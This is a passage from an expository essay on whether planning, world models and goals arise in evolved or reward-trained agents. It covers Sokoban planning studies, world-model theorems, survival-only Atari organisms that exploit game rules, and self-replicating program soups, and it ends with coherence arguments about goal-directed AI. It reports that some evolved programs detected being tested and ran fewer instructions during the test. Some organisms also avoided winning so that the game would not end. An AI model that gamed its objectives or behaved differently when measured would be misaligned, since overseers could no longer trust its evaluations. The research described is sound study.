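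If the creature expects to visit the food's cell once, in three steps, and the discount is 0.8, then M for that cell is 0.8³ = 0.512. If the food is worth 60, the cell adds 30.7 to the starting point's value. When the creature learns that the food is now worth −20, that contribution immediately becomes −10.2. But a new wall doesn't change the stored 0.512 until the creature has walked the blocked route from the start. In Russek and colleagues' simulations, this method passed the changed-reward test and failed the detour test, whatever its settings.

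Passing both tests is better evidence, but it doesn't show when the planning happens. An agent can also store past experiences and replay them while it rests, updating its values each time. Russek and colleagues note that enough replay can have the same effect as planning at the moment of choice. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* points out that failures can also reveal which earlier results an agent is reusing instead of recomputing.

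### Three worlds and six designs

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, an early experiment, compared several of these designs by evolving simulated agents in three small worlds. Each world has sixteen states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions. A rule determines the next state, and a fitness function scores each state −1, 0 or 1. An agent senses only the number of its current state, written as four binary digits.

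In the count-flip world, each action flips one of the four digits. States with two 1s score 1, states with three or four 1s score −1, and the rest score 0. In mod-inc, the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, and the score depends on the remainder after dividing the new number by 3. In small-world, the agent moves forward by one to three states, following a cycle of three, while the scores repeat in a cycle of four.

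Batali and Grundy built three kinds of agent, each in a version with fixed networks and a version that learned:

- A response network chooses an action directly from the current state. In the learning version, an evolved evaluator rates each new state, and its rating trains the responses.
- A value predictor rates each of the four actions in the current state, and the agent takes the one with the highest rating. In the learning version, the predictor learns to forecast the evaluator's rating of the next state.
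- A model predicts the next state for each action, an evaluator rates the four predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest rating. In the learning version, the model learns from the states that actually follow.

Batali and Grundy began each simulation with 60 agents that had random settings. Evaluators never changed during an agent's life. Agents with higher scores were more likely to leave copies, and most copies had small random changes. Agents with fixed networks visited each state once, while learning agents did so 100 or 500 times. Every combination was run ten times.

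The agents never received their scores. Ackley and Littman had given their evaluation networks direct readings of health and energy, but this experiment's evaluators received only a state's number, so only selection could make their ratings useful. The experimenters still wrote the fitness function, so the experiment had a designed objective. It can show how inner evaluations and models evolve, but not whether selection produces them when births and deaths are the only feedback.

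The table gives mean scores at generation 200, with 500 rounds of learning for the learning agents.

| Design | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | 0.685 | 0.447 | 0.441 |
| Responses trained by an evolved evaluator | 0.627 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Inborn value predictor | 0.771 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| Learned value predictor | 0.616 | 0.430 | 0.545 |
| Inborn model | 0.534 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
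| Learned model | 0.479 | 0.294 | 0.545 |

Scores are safer to compare within a world than between worlds, because Batali and Grundy probably rescaled them. They describe each score as an average per action, but in count-flip that average could never exceed 0.5. Every action flips a digit, so an agent can enter a state worth 1 at most every other step.

### Why more machinery did not always help

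In small-world, the results partly support the idea that more advanced designs do better. Adding an evolved evaluator raised the mean score of response networks from 0.441 to 0.632, and adding learning raised the mean score of model-based agents from 0.383 to 0.545. But the learned model scored lower than the trained responses and barely higher than the inborn value predictor, which did not learn. In count-flip and mod-inc, the learned model had the lowest score of any design.

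One reason is that evolution has to set up every extra part. The inborn model needed about 35% more connection weights than the other fixed designs, so evolution had a larger space to search. The inborn value predictor had an advantage because its rule for choosing the highest-rated action was built in. It only needed to rank the actions correctly, even if the ratings were wrong.

Learning also takes time. Scoring began with an agent's first action, so its early mistakes lowered its average even if it eventually behaved as well as an agent with good inborn responses.

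These disadvantages are worth accepting when a hard problem becomes easier to solve by splitting it as Rayo and Robson proposed, with evolution supplying the values and each agent learning the rest. To find out when this split helps, Batali and Grundy measured how unpredictable each world's scores and transitions were. Small-world was the easiest to predict on both measures (0.42 for scores and 0.76 for transitions, against about 0.6 and 1.0 in the other two worlds). But its two cycles are out of step, which makes the best action harder to find directly than in count-flip (0.73 against 0.59). In count-flip, an agent can do well with a simple rule that keeps the number of 1s low, so a model adds little.

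Prediction without evaluation has given mixed results too. In *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, Nayak and Fox describe a 1994 experiment by Nolfi, Elman and Parisi in which selection favoured simulated agents for finding food on a grid. Agents that also learned to predict their next sensor readings evolved to find more food. Nayak and Fox tried the same idea with simulated robots in a continuous arena. Over 50 generations, the best robots that learned to predict collected 8.9 pucks on average, compared with 10.1 for the best that didn't learn. They had only one population of each kind, so the difference could easily be luck.

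None of Batali and Grundy's agents looked more than one step ahead, so their experiment provides little evidence about longer plans. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated prey and predators that hunt by sight. Planning gave the prey a significant advantage on land but not in water, where animals can't see as far. The advantage was greatest in savanna-like habitats with patches of open ground and cover. According to *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, planning might not evolve even where it would be useful, because a larger brain needs more energy and inborn rules or simple associations often work nearly as well.

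### Useful errors in values and models

The evaluators that evolved in Batali and Grundy's worlds were inaccurate, though some of their errors were useful. Among agents with trained responses, the correlation between an evaluator's ratings and the real scores levelled off at about 0.25 in count-flip with 100 rounds of learning. It reached about 0.4 in mod-inc and just over 0.7 in small-world.

For example, one evaluator in small-world rated states 2, 10 and 14 highly, although each scores 0. From state 12, an agent can only reach state 13, which scores −1, or states 14 and 15, which score 0. By overrating state 14, the evaluator trained the agent to go there and avoid 13. An accurate evaluator would have rated 14 as average, and the training method treated every rating of 0.5 or less as a sign of a wrong action.

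The models had stranger errors. One agent's learned model always predicted a state numbered 8 or higher. Scores in small-world repeat every four states, so states 4 and 8 score the same. From state 1, the agent correctly chose the action that leads to state 4, because its model predicted that the action would lead to state 8. Its evaluator rated state 4 close to zero instead of 1, but this did no harm because the model never predicted state 4.

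Some errors were harmful. From state 2, the same model predicted that three different actions would all lead to state 8. They actually lead to states 3, 4 and 5, which score 0, 1 and −1, so the agent chose more or less at random between a good result and a bad one.

Over the generations, the models' average error rose slightly while the agents' performance improved, even though the models learned directly from real outcomes. Batali and Grundy explain this by the order in which the models and evaluators evolved. Early evaluators were poor, so an accurate model gave an agent no advantage. Selection favoured models whose errors happened to produce good choices when combined with a poor evaluator. Later evaluators then adapted to those distorted predictions. Neither the model nor the evaluator alone is therefore a reliable guide to the agent's behaviour.

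### Planning that nobody built

Batali and Grundy designed a model and a method of choosing for each agent. Researchers have more recently looked for planning in agents designed without either. These "model-free" agents learn behaviour from reward, without a separate component that predicts what will happen next.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. Pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's neural network has three layers of memory and updates them three times before each move. The researchers say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does.

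They first looked for plans in the network's memory. They trained simple classifiers to read from the memory, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The classifiers did far better with the agent's memory than with the board alone, so the network had already worked out much of this information.

When the researchers mapped these predictions onto the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was impossible. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan. In some examples, the agent also changed its plan when a wall appeared on the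 board, a situation similar to the blocked-path test on the creature's grid.

The strongest evidence came from changing the plans. Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. They altered the agent's memory to remove the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the walking puzzles and 80.6% of the pushing puzzles by the long route. Random changes of similar size succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. When they altered the first layer instead, the success rate for the pushing puzzles was 56.2%.

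In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in another Sokoban network trained without a built-in model. They found connections that represent how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. These connections extend a planned route one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

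*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis (2025)* reports similar behaviour in a more natural setting. Model-free agents with memory explored a simulated foraging world, returned to places they had visited, and searched where they were uncertain. This is weaker evidence of planning, because simpler mechanisms might produce the same movements.

The Sokoban network's design probably made planning easier to learn. Its memory has the same 8 by 8 layout as the board, and its repeated updates give a plan time to spread. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

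### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at enough different goals. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a series of subgoals, such as reaching the food and then returning to the start, or a choice between several series. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest series.

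The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that

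|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if a step north succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate for goals up to depth 51, the estimate is within 0.084 of the true value. At depth 201, it's within 0.042.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose someone asks the agent to try the step north ten times and to commit, with its first move, to either at most r successes or more than r. With a true success rate of 80%, there is a 32% chance of at most seven successes and a 62% chance of at most eight. An ideal agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is seven and on "at most r" when r is eight. From this switch, an observer can infer that the success rate is around 80% without looking inside the agent. An agent that makes mistakes switches less precisely, so the estimate is less accurate.

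Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the world's rules with low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

A second theorem shows that an agent concerned only with the next step doesn't need to know these probabilities. It only needs to know which action is most likely to bring the desired result, and many different sets of probabilities would favour the same action. A creature can therefore have excellent reflexes without containing a model that anyone could recover from its choices.

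Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe, and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average across a set of test goals. It also proves that agents that can't see everything need memory that separates situations with clearly different futures. Nayebi stresses that these arguments apply only to distinctions that the goals test.

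In these theorems, "world model" covers more than a separate part of an agent that makes predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents (2026)* notes that people use the term for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can be regarded as containing an implicit model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Showing that an agent plans requires examining its internals, as the Sokoban experiments did.

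Both lines of work show that a system can develop planning, or the knowledge planning requires, when nobody has built it in. Neither shows goals arising without a designer, because researchers trained the Sokoban agents with reward and the agents in the theorem receive their goals from outside. The creature on the grid has one inherited evaluation and receives no other goals, so the theorem doesn't require it to contain a world model, however well it feeds itself.

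## Experiments in which birth and death are the only feedback

The Sokoban agents had a reward function, and Batali and Grundy's agents had a fitness function. To find out what selection produces without either, researchers have to build worlds in which agents only live, copy themselves and die. The behaviour that evolves there can look purposeful, but the agents compute very little.

### Foraging on a beach

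Bejjani and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. Their simulation is an ecological game that records births but has no rewards. Each agent observes only part of a grid of land and water, which has up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The largest runs supported more than 60,000 agents at a time.

Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies consist of. Every action uses some water and energy. Energy grows slowly on uneaten biomass, and the total amount of biomass never changes. Agents lose health when they run short of a resource and as they age. An agent dies when its health reaches zero, and whatever it was carrying falls onto its cell. An agent with enough spare resources can reproduce, and its mutated child appears directly behind it.

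Each network has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and turns the current sensor readings into a probability for each action. It has no memory and its weights stay fixed for life, so the same readings always produce the same probabilities. The agents can't learn and, unlike Ackley and Littman's agents, they inherit no evaluation to learn from. They therefore act on evolved reflexes rather than plans, though each response can depend on many readings at once.

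The first experiment took place on a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. Some populations could sense only their own bodies and the resources in their own cell. Others also had a compass that showed which way they were facing.

In a typical run without a compass, on a 256 by 256 grid, all the agents that started on land had died of thirst by step 5,000, while those in the water had multiplied. After that, agents occasionally wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on the land. By step 50,000, the land held nearly twice as much uneaten biomass as before, and too little remained in the water to support a large population. The last agent died at about step 185,000.

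A run with a compass began the same way, but at around step 150,000, some agents started to walk inland, eat and return to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived until the experiment ended at two million steps.

Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and counted it whenever the biomass on land fell at least 10% below its highest level. They ran each version four times at each size:

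| Grid | Agents at the start | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

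Only one run without a compass counted as mining, and its biomass fell by 12%, barely past the threshold. With a compass, biomass also fell little in the largest world, by 11% to 16%, compared with 35% to 49% on the 256 by 256 grid. These percentages are a poor guide to how well the agents foraged, because agents that forage near the shore clear a smaller share of a wider beach.

A larger set of 192 runs gives firmer evidence. Populations on the 512 by 512 grid went extinct at about 4% of the rate on the 128 by 128 grid, and a compass reduced the extinction rate to about 3% of the rate without one. Mining appeared about six times as readily on the larger grid, and about 35 times as readily with a compass as without one.

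An agent without memory can make a return trip because the amount of water in its body differs between the outward and return journeys, and so can serve as a memory. If the water lies to the west, the agent can walk east while it carries plenty of water and west when its water runs low. An agent without a compass can still sense that it is short of water, but its network has no input that distinguishes west from east.

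Results on other maps fit this rule, although Bejjani and colleagues did not extract it from the networks. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. It evolved in only three of four runs beside a channel and two of four beside a lake, where no such easy rule works. An observer could say that the agents fetch food from inland and come back before they die of thirst. That description would predict the agents' movements well, but a few inherited responses to direction and water level would be enough to produce them.

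World size mattered partly because useful new variants usually disappear by chance, and larger populations have more births and therefore more mutants. To test whether a large world behaves like many small ones side by side, the researchers compared four runs on the 512 by 512 grid with 16 on the 256 by 256 grid and 64 on the 128 by 128 grid, so that each set had the same total number of cells and starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. One likely reason is that neighbours can resettle an empty part of a large world, whereas a small world that empties stays empty.

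### Sight and attack

The second experiment was set in an ocean, where agents could also attack. An attack killed every agent in the 3 by 3 square in front of the attacker, which could then eat what its victims left behind. In half the runs, agents could see the 7 by 7 cells around them.

Sight made foraging more efficient. On the 512 by 512 grid, sighted agents spent 26% of their actions on moving and 53% on eating, compared with 42% and 40% for blind agents. On the largest grid, the sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents and the blind ones about 23,000.

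Sighted agents also killed about 75 agents for every 100 attacks, which suggests skilled hunting. The table compares sighted and blind agents, excluding one blind population that went extinct in the smallest world.

| Grid | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind | Actions spent attacking, sighted | Actions spent attacking, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
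| 256 × 256 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 512 × 512 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

In the smallest world, blind agents did slightly better than sighted ones. A single attack can kill several agents, and blind agents sometimes crowded into the corners, where even an unaimed attack would hit another agent. One blind population averaged 1.07 kills per attack. The kill rate alone is therefore weak evidence of aim. The largest world gives stronger evidence, because sighted agents there attacked about a quarter as often as blind ones and killed three times as many agents per attack.

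A test of different fields of view adds some support. Agents that saw only the 3 by 3 patch around them behaved much like blind ones, and a 9 by 9 patch gave no clear advantage over 7 by 7. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory gains little from seeing distant cells, because these rarely change which action is best at that moment.

### Games played only to stay alive

Schmidgall and Hays had already shown on a much smaller scale that agents can evolve to do well in standard test environments without a reward. Their organisms lived in a single row of cells (32 cells in the first experiment). Each organism played its own copy of a game, using a small neural network with 32 hidden neurons. The network had some memory but didn't learn. At every step, an organism had a fixed chance of trying to copy itself, with random changes, into a neighbouring cell. The attempt failed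 if that cell was occupied. An organism that met the game's condition for death disappeared.

Suppose an organism has a 1% chance per step of trying to copy itself, and an empty cell is available for half the attempts. It then leaves 0.5 copies on average if it lives for 100 steps, and 7.5 if it lives for 1,500. Copying takes nothing from the parent, so Schmidgall and Hays had in effect made a long life and high fitness almost the same thing. For the marsupials that die after mating, living long conflicts with having many offspring.

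In the first game, an organism had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole tipped too far. The first 200 organisms survived for about 100 steps on average. Around the 225th, the average jumped to 1,500, and after the 300th, an organism appeared that never dropped the pole. Its descendants soon filled the row. Births and evolution then stopped because no organism died and no cell was free.

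Schmidgall and Hays then adapted several Atari video games:

| Game | What ended a life | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Letting the ball past | Holding the paddle where the opponent always returns the ball to it, in an endless rally |
| Boxing, first version | Falling behind on points | Scoring only when necessary and dodging until the two-minute timer ran out |
| Boxing, second version | Taking a single punch | Standing in a corner and punching, so that the opponent walked into the punches and backed away |
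| Space Invaders | Losing the game, or destroying the last alien, which also ended it | Destroying every alien except one, then dodging its fire |

The best Pong and Space Invaders players avoided winning, because winning would have ended the game. Researchers usually describe tricks like these as exploiting a flaw in a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprising results from more than 50 researchers, and has a separate category for cases where evolution satisfied a fitness function in an unintended way. Schmidgall and Hays's organisms, which had no score, instead exploited a difference between the condition for staying alive and the way people expect the games to go.

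None of this required an organism to represent its own survival. The Pong player only had to bring its paddle to one position and leave it there. The opposing paddle followed fixed rules, so the same rally then repeated indefinitely.

In other experiments, organisms also had to earn energy. When Pong players needed points to stay alive, they evolved to hold the paddle where the ball could bounce off its side, so that they sometimes scored and never lost a point. A two-jointed robot arm gained energy when its tip touched a target that kept moving to new positions. The arm spun in circles while bending and stretching, so that it swept across every possible position instead of reaching for the target. After the researchers made movement use energy, the arm evolved the slow, precise reaching they had expected.

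The method worked less well on a simulated two-legged walker whose movements were partly random. Average lifespans rose and then crashed, and the population sometimes died out. Each organism had only one life, so a good walker could fall by chance before copying itself. Every copy also carried mutations. The populations became much more stable once the researchers made 90% of copies exact and let organisms copy themselves into any cell.

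Schmidgall and Hays report the first solution they obtained for each task. That protects against picking the most impressive one, but it doesn't show how often the same behaviour would evolve again.

### When copying is not supplied

In all these worlds, the simulator makes the copies. An agent has to qualify for reproduction, but it contains no instructions for building a child. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) removed this built-in copying and asked whether copying could arise by itself.

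The simulation starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In the main programming language, BFF, ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions that move pointers, change or copy a byte, or control a loop. In each round, or epoch, the simulator joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one 128-byte program, then splits the result back into two. A running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The simulator never adds or removes programs, so a birth and a death happen together, when one program overwrites another with a copy of itself.

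In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Takeovers happened about as often without random mutation. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, although a hand-written replicator took over within that time in 22% of runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other, not because of lucky starting bytes or mutations.

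One replicator was a short loop that copied itself byte by byte onto its partner. It wrote the copy backwards, but the program was a palindrome, so the copy matched the original. The loop had no sensors, stored no energy and evaluated nothing.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, offer a simpler explanation of how the first replicators arise. The original study, which two of them had worked on, could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. The new method tests each program directly by running it next to random bytes, running the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and continuing for five rounds to see whether most of the bytes survive. The researchers then compared the soup with a procedure that just generates random programs.

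| Source of programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last mixture works well because each program is 64 bytes long, so a pointer that starts at 64 already points to the beginning of the partner. With this mixture, random sampling needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup did.

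The advantage comes from knowing which bytes are useful. Knierim and colleagues also kept the old programs and randomly changed one byte in a hundred, a rate similar to the soup's own. When all bytes were equally likely, they had to test 440 million programs. With the best mixture of bytes they needed about one million, which is still fewer than the soup needed. So interaction between programs is not an especially powerful way to find a first replicator, though it does far better than undirected mutation at the same rate.

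A program that only mutates on its own can't take over the soup, even if it could copy itself perfectly, because it never interacts with another program that it could overwrite. In another test, the researchers limited how far the soup could combine previously copied pieces into longer strings. Replicators still appeared but failed to take over. The first replicator can therefore arise by accident, and selection begins only when copies and their variants compete for space.

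How likely that accident is depends on the programming language. In variants of Forth, another language, almost every soup produced a takeover within 1,000 epochs, partly because a single byte could copy itself. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant of SUBLEQ that needed only 25 bytes, and replicators still didn't appear. When they inserted one by hand, it often took over quickly, so the difficulty was in producing the first replicator.

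In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to their neighbours' states) that can carry out any computation but provably can't sustain self-replication beyond trivial cases. Small computing units move along a row and mark every cell they leave. A unit halts if it meets another unit or a cell that another has marked. Each unit can compute within its own territory, but no information passes between territories, so no unit can build a working copy of itself elsewhere. A system's ability to run any program therefore doesn't guarantee that selection can operate in it.

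### Where evolution stalled

Once copying has begun, evolution often settles down after an early burst of change. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reviews and repeats experiments that Nils Aall Barricelli ran in 1953, perhaps the first of this kind. Barricelli's organisms were numbers in a row of 512 cells. Each number copied itself to a position that depended on its value, and another rule settled collisions. Groups of numbers formed that could only reproduce together, and parasites appeared. But when the same collision rule applied everywhere, evolution stopped producing new forms. Using different rules in different parts of the row kept it active for longer.

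Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1991, had a similar history. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes how Ray put one hand-written, self-copying program into a block of computer memory. When the memory was full, the system removed older programs to make room. The programs evolved to copy themselves faster, and some became parasites that relied on other programs to reproduce. Others then became resistant to the parasites. Every run eventually reached a point where new variants made no difference to reproduction.

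Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, used a platform called Genesis to investigate what causes such stalls. Genesis has 512 agents living on a grid where two chemicals spread and react. Each agent senses the chemicals around it and its own energy, and then moves, secretes a chemical or does nothing. The system rejects offspring whose genomes require too much upkeep. One regulator adjusts the limits to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable, and another stores unusual genomes and brings them back when novelty runs low.

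In the first experiment, Sharma phased out a fitness score over 2,000 generations and followed 12 runs for 10,000 generations. A run counted as active if at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 stayed active, but with so few runs the true rate could lie between 30% and 83%. When Sharma switched off either regulator, more than 90% of runs failed. Sharma also measured the complexity of the agents' behaviour by compressing a record of it. In every successful run, this complexity levelled off between 140 and 155.

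Sharma then tested whether agents could exceed this limit by changing their surroundings. In ten runs, agents could secrete a long-lasting chemical. In ten control runs, secretion used the same energy but produced no chemical. After 50,000 generations, complexity had grown in neither group, and a measure of the complexity of the agents' action sequences was 0.068 in both. This null result is well controlled because the groups differed only in whether the chemical was present. It applies to agents with this simple kind of genome.

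Later versions gave the agents networks that could grow, and protected new designs from established competitors. In Sharma's preliminary results, networks grew from about 52 to 467 nodes over 5,000 generations, while the agents' environments also evolved. Sharma argues that the added structure is useful, because performance collapsed when 90% of the connections were removed. But performance was stable with up to 80% removed, so much of the network seems to have been unnecessary for the tasks tested. These tests used only one random seed.

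It is also doubtful that Genesis lacks a fitness function. Sharma (2026) explains in *Genesis* that the system chooses survivors by comparing agents' energy efficiency, success in getting resources and stability of interactions. One agent beats another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. This produces no single score, but an experimenter chose the three qualities and a program measures them to decide which agents survive. This method is closer to a fitness function than anything in Bejjani and colleagues' world or in the soup of programs.

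### Is the objective hidden in the rules?

The same doubt applies to all these worlds, because people wrote their rules for energy, death and copying, and those rules determine which behaviours spread. A critic can say that the designers removed the reward function and then built the objective into the world. According to Taylor, Ray claimed in 1991 that self-reproducing programs are free to invent their own fitness functions, while Miconi and others replied that the programmer always has to design some part of reproduction. Taylor thinks that how much the programmer has to design in advance depends on how a virtual world separates organisms from their environment.

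The critic is largely right about Schmidgall and Hays's games. Longer-lived organisms leave more copies there, so a reward of 1 for every step alive would favour much the same behaviour. The researchers also set the energy rules to get particular results. In a tank game called *BattleZone*, organisms that only had to stay alive drove around avoiding enemies. To produce fighting, the researchers made destroying tanks the source of food, and organisms evolved to destroy about 102 tanks in a typical game.

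The rules that researchers set also influence what evolves in Bejjani and colleagues' world. When the researchers halved the damage from an attack, agents attacked less often and less effectively, spent more time foraging and became more numerous. When they spread the initial biomass over a sixteenth of the cells instead of a quarter, the peak size of the surviving populations fell from about 3,800 to 1,600, and extinction became more likely.

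But a rule can favour a behaviour that nobody chose as a goal. On the beach, walking inland was usually fatal at first. The bodies of the agents that died there then made the land a richer source of food, so walking inland became worthwhile for any agent that could find its way back, even though the rules had not changed. A designer scoring inland trips in advance would have had to foresee that these deaths would make the trips worthwhile.

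Selection favours whatever leaves more copies in every world with inheritance, so the critic could answer that the hidden objective was always to leave as many copies as possible. But that objective doesn't predict whether agents will forage inland, crowd into corners or attack their neighbours. Someone could fit a reward function to whatever evolved, but that would not show that the designers had put it there.

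One experiment combined a written goal with unplanned copying in a way that separates their effects. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in the instructions of the Z80 microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. When running time carried no penalty, a program that gave correct answers was always allowed to interact with another, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Solving the task did not produce a copy, so even a successful program still had to copy itself.

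The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell, even though the designers were encouraging programs to solve them. Later, replicators appeared that needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

These compact replicators also took over when Cicala and colleagues removed the advantage for solving tasks, though more slowly. They were more likely to keep working after a mutation, so more of their descendants could copy themselves. Selection favoured this resistance to mutation even though the system had no rule about it and did not measure it.

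To see whether programs would become more efficient, the researchers then made each program's chance of interacting fall with the number of steps it used in the test. Programs evolved that distinguished the test from an ordinary interaction and ran fewer instructions during the test.

Lehman and colleagues give a general explanation for why designers miss such outcomes: nobody can know what many programs will do without running them, even if every rule is known. Their collection doesn't show how often evolution surprises its designers, because they picked the most striking of 90 submissions. They also warn that people overestimate afterwards how predictable a result was. Someone who has watched a Space Invaders player spare the last alien can easily trace this to the rule that ends the game when no aliens are left. Schmidgall and Hays kept that rule from the original game, but they still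 describe clearing the screen as the strategy one would have expected.

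## When behaviour amounts to a preference

In Bejjani and colleagues' world, some agents evolved to forage inland, and an observer could describe them as maximising their time alive. The observer could also find a reward function that fits the agents that walked inland and died of thirst. If every possible behaviour fits some reward function, then every creature acts as if it were maximising something, and we learn nothing about a particular creature by pointing this out.

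### Every behaviour is optimal for something

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell favoured simple reward functions by adding a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states.

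It is also easy to write a reward function that singles out whatever a creature did. Let h be the history of everything the creature has sensed and done so far, and let π(h) be the action it takes next. Then define

R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

The creature receives the highest possible reward under R at every step, and a creature that ever acted differently would receive less. If the creature pushes against a wall until it starves, R rewards pushing, but R would have rewarded walking if the creature had walked round the wall instead. Since R can only be written down once the behaviour is known, it can't be used to predict what the creature will do.

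This weakens a well-known argument about advanced AI. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each exchange it prefers. A trader can keep offering it these exchanges until it has no money left. Such cases are used in coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a competent agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. Some people concluded from this that advanced AI will pursue goals, and Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't follow. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments at least imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which Grace defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

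Selection can create such a pressure on the creature's grid. A creature that keeps walking round the same few cells uses energy and gains nothing, so it leaves fewer copies than one that stops. But this pressure comes from the rule that movement uses energy, not from logic alone, and the creatures that stop may still have only reflexes. So Shah's objection is correct about what the arguments prove, and whether there is a pressure towards goals depends on what the selecting process penalises.

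Limiting what the reward can depend on is one way to give "acts as if it optimised" some content. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, let it depend on chosen features of the world, such as the agent's position, but not on the agent's actions. They mention penalising complicated reward functions as an alternative. Suppose a creature paces between two cells, although it could stay in either. No reward that depends only on its position makes pacing the single best policy. If one cell gives more reward, staying there is better, and if both give the same, standing still is just as good as pacing.

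### Selection rewritten as a reward

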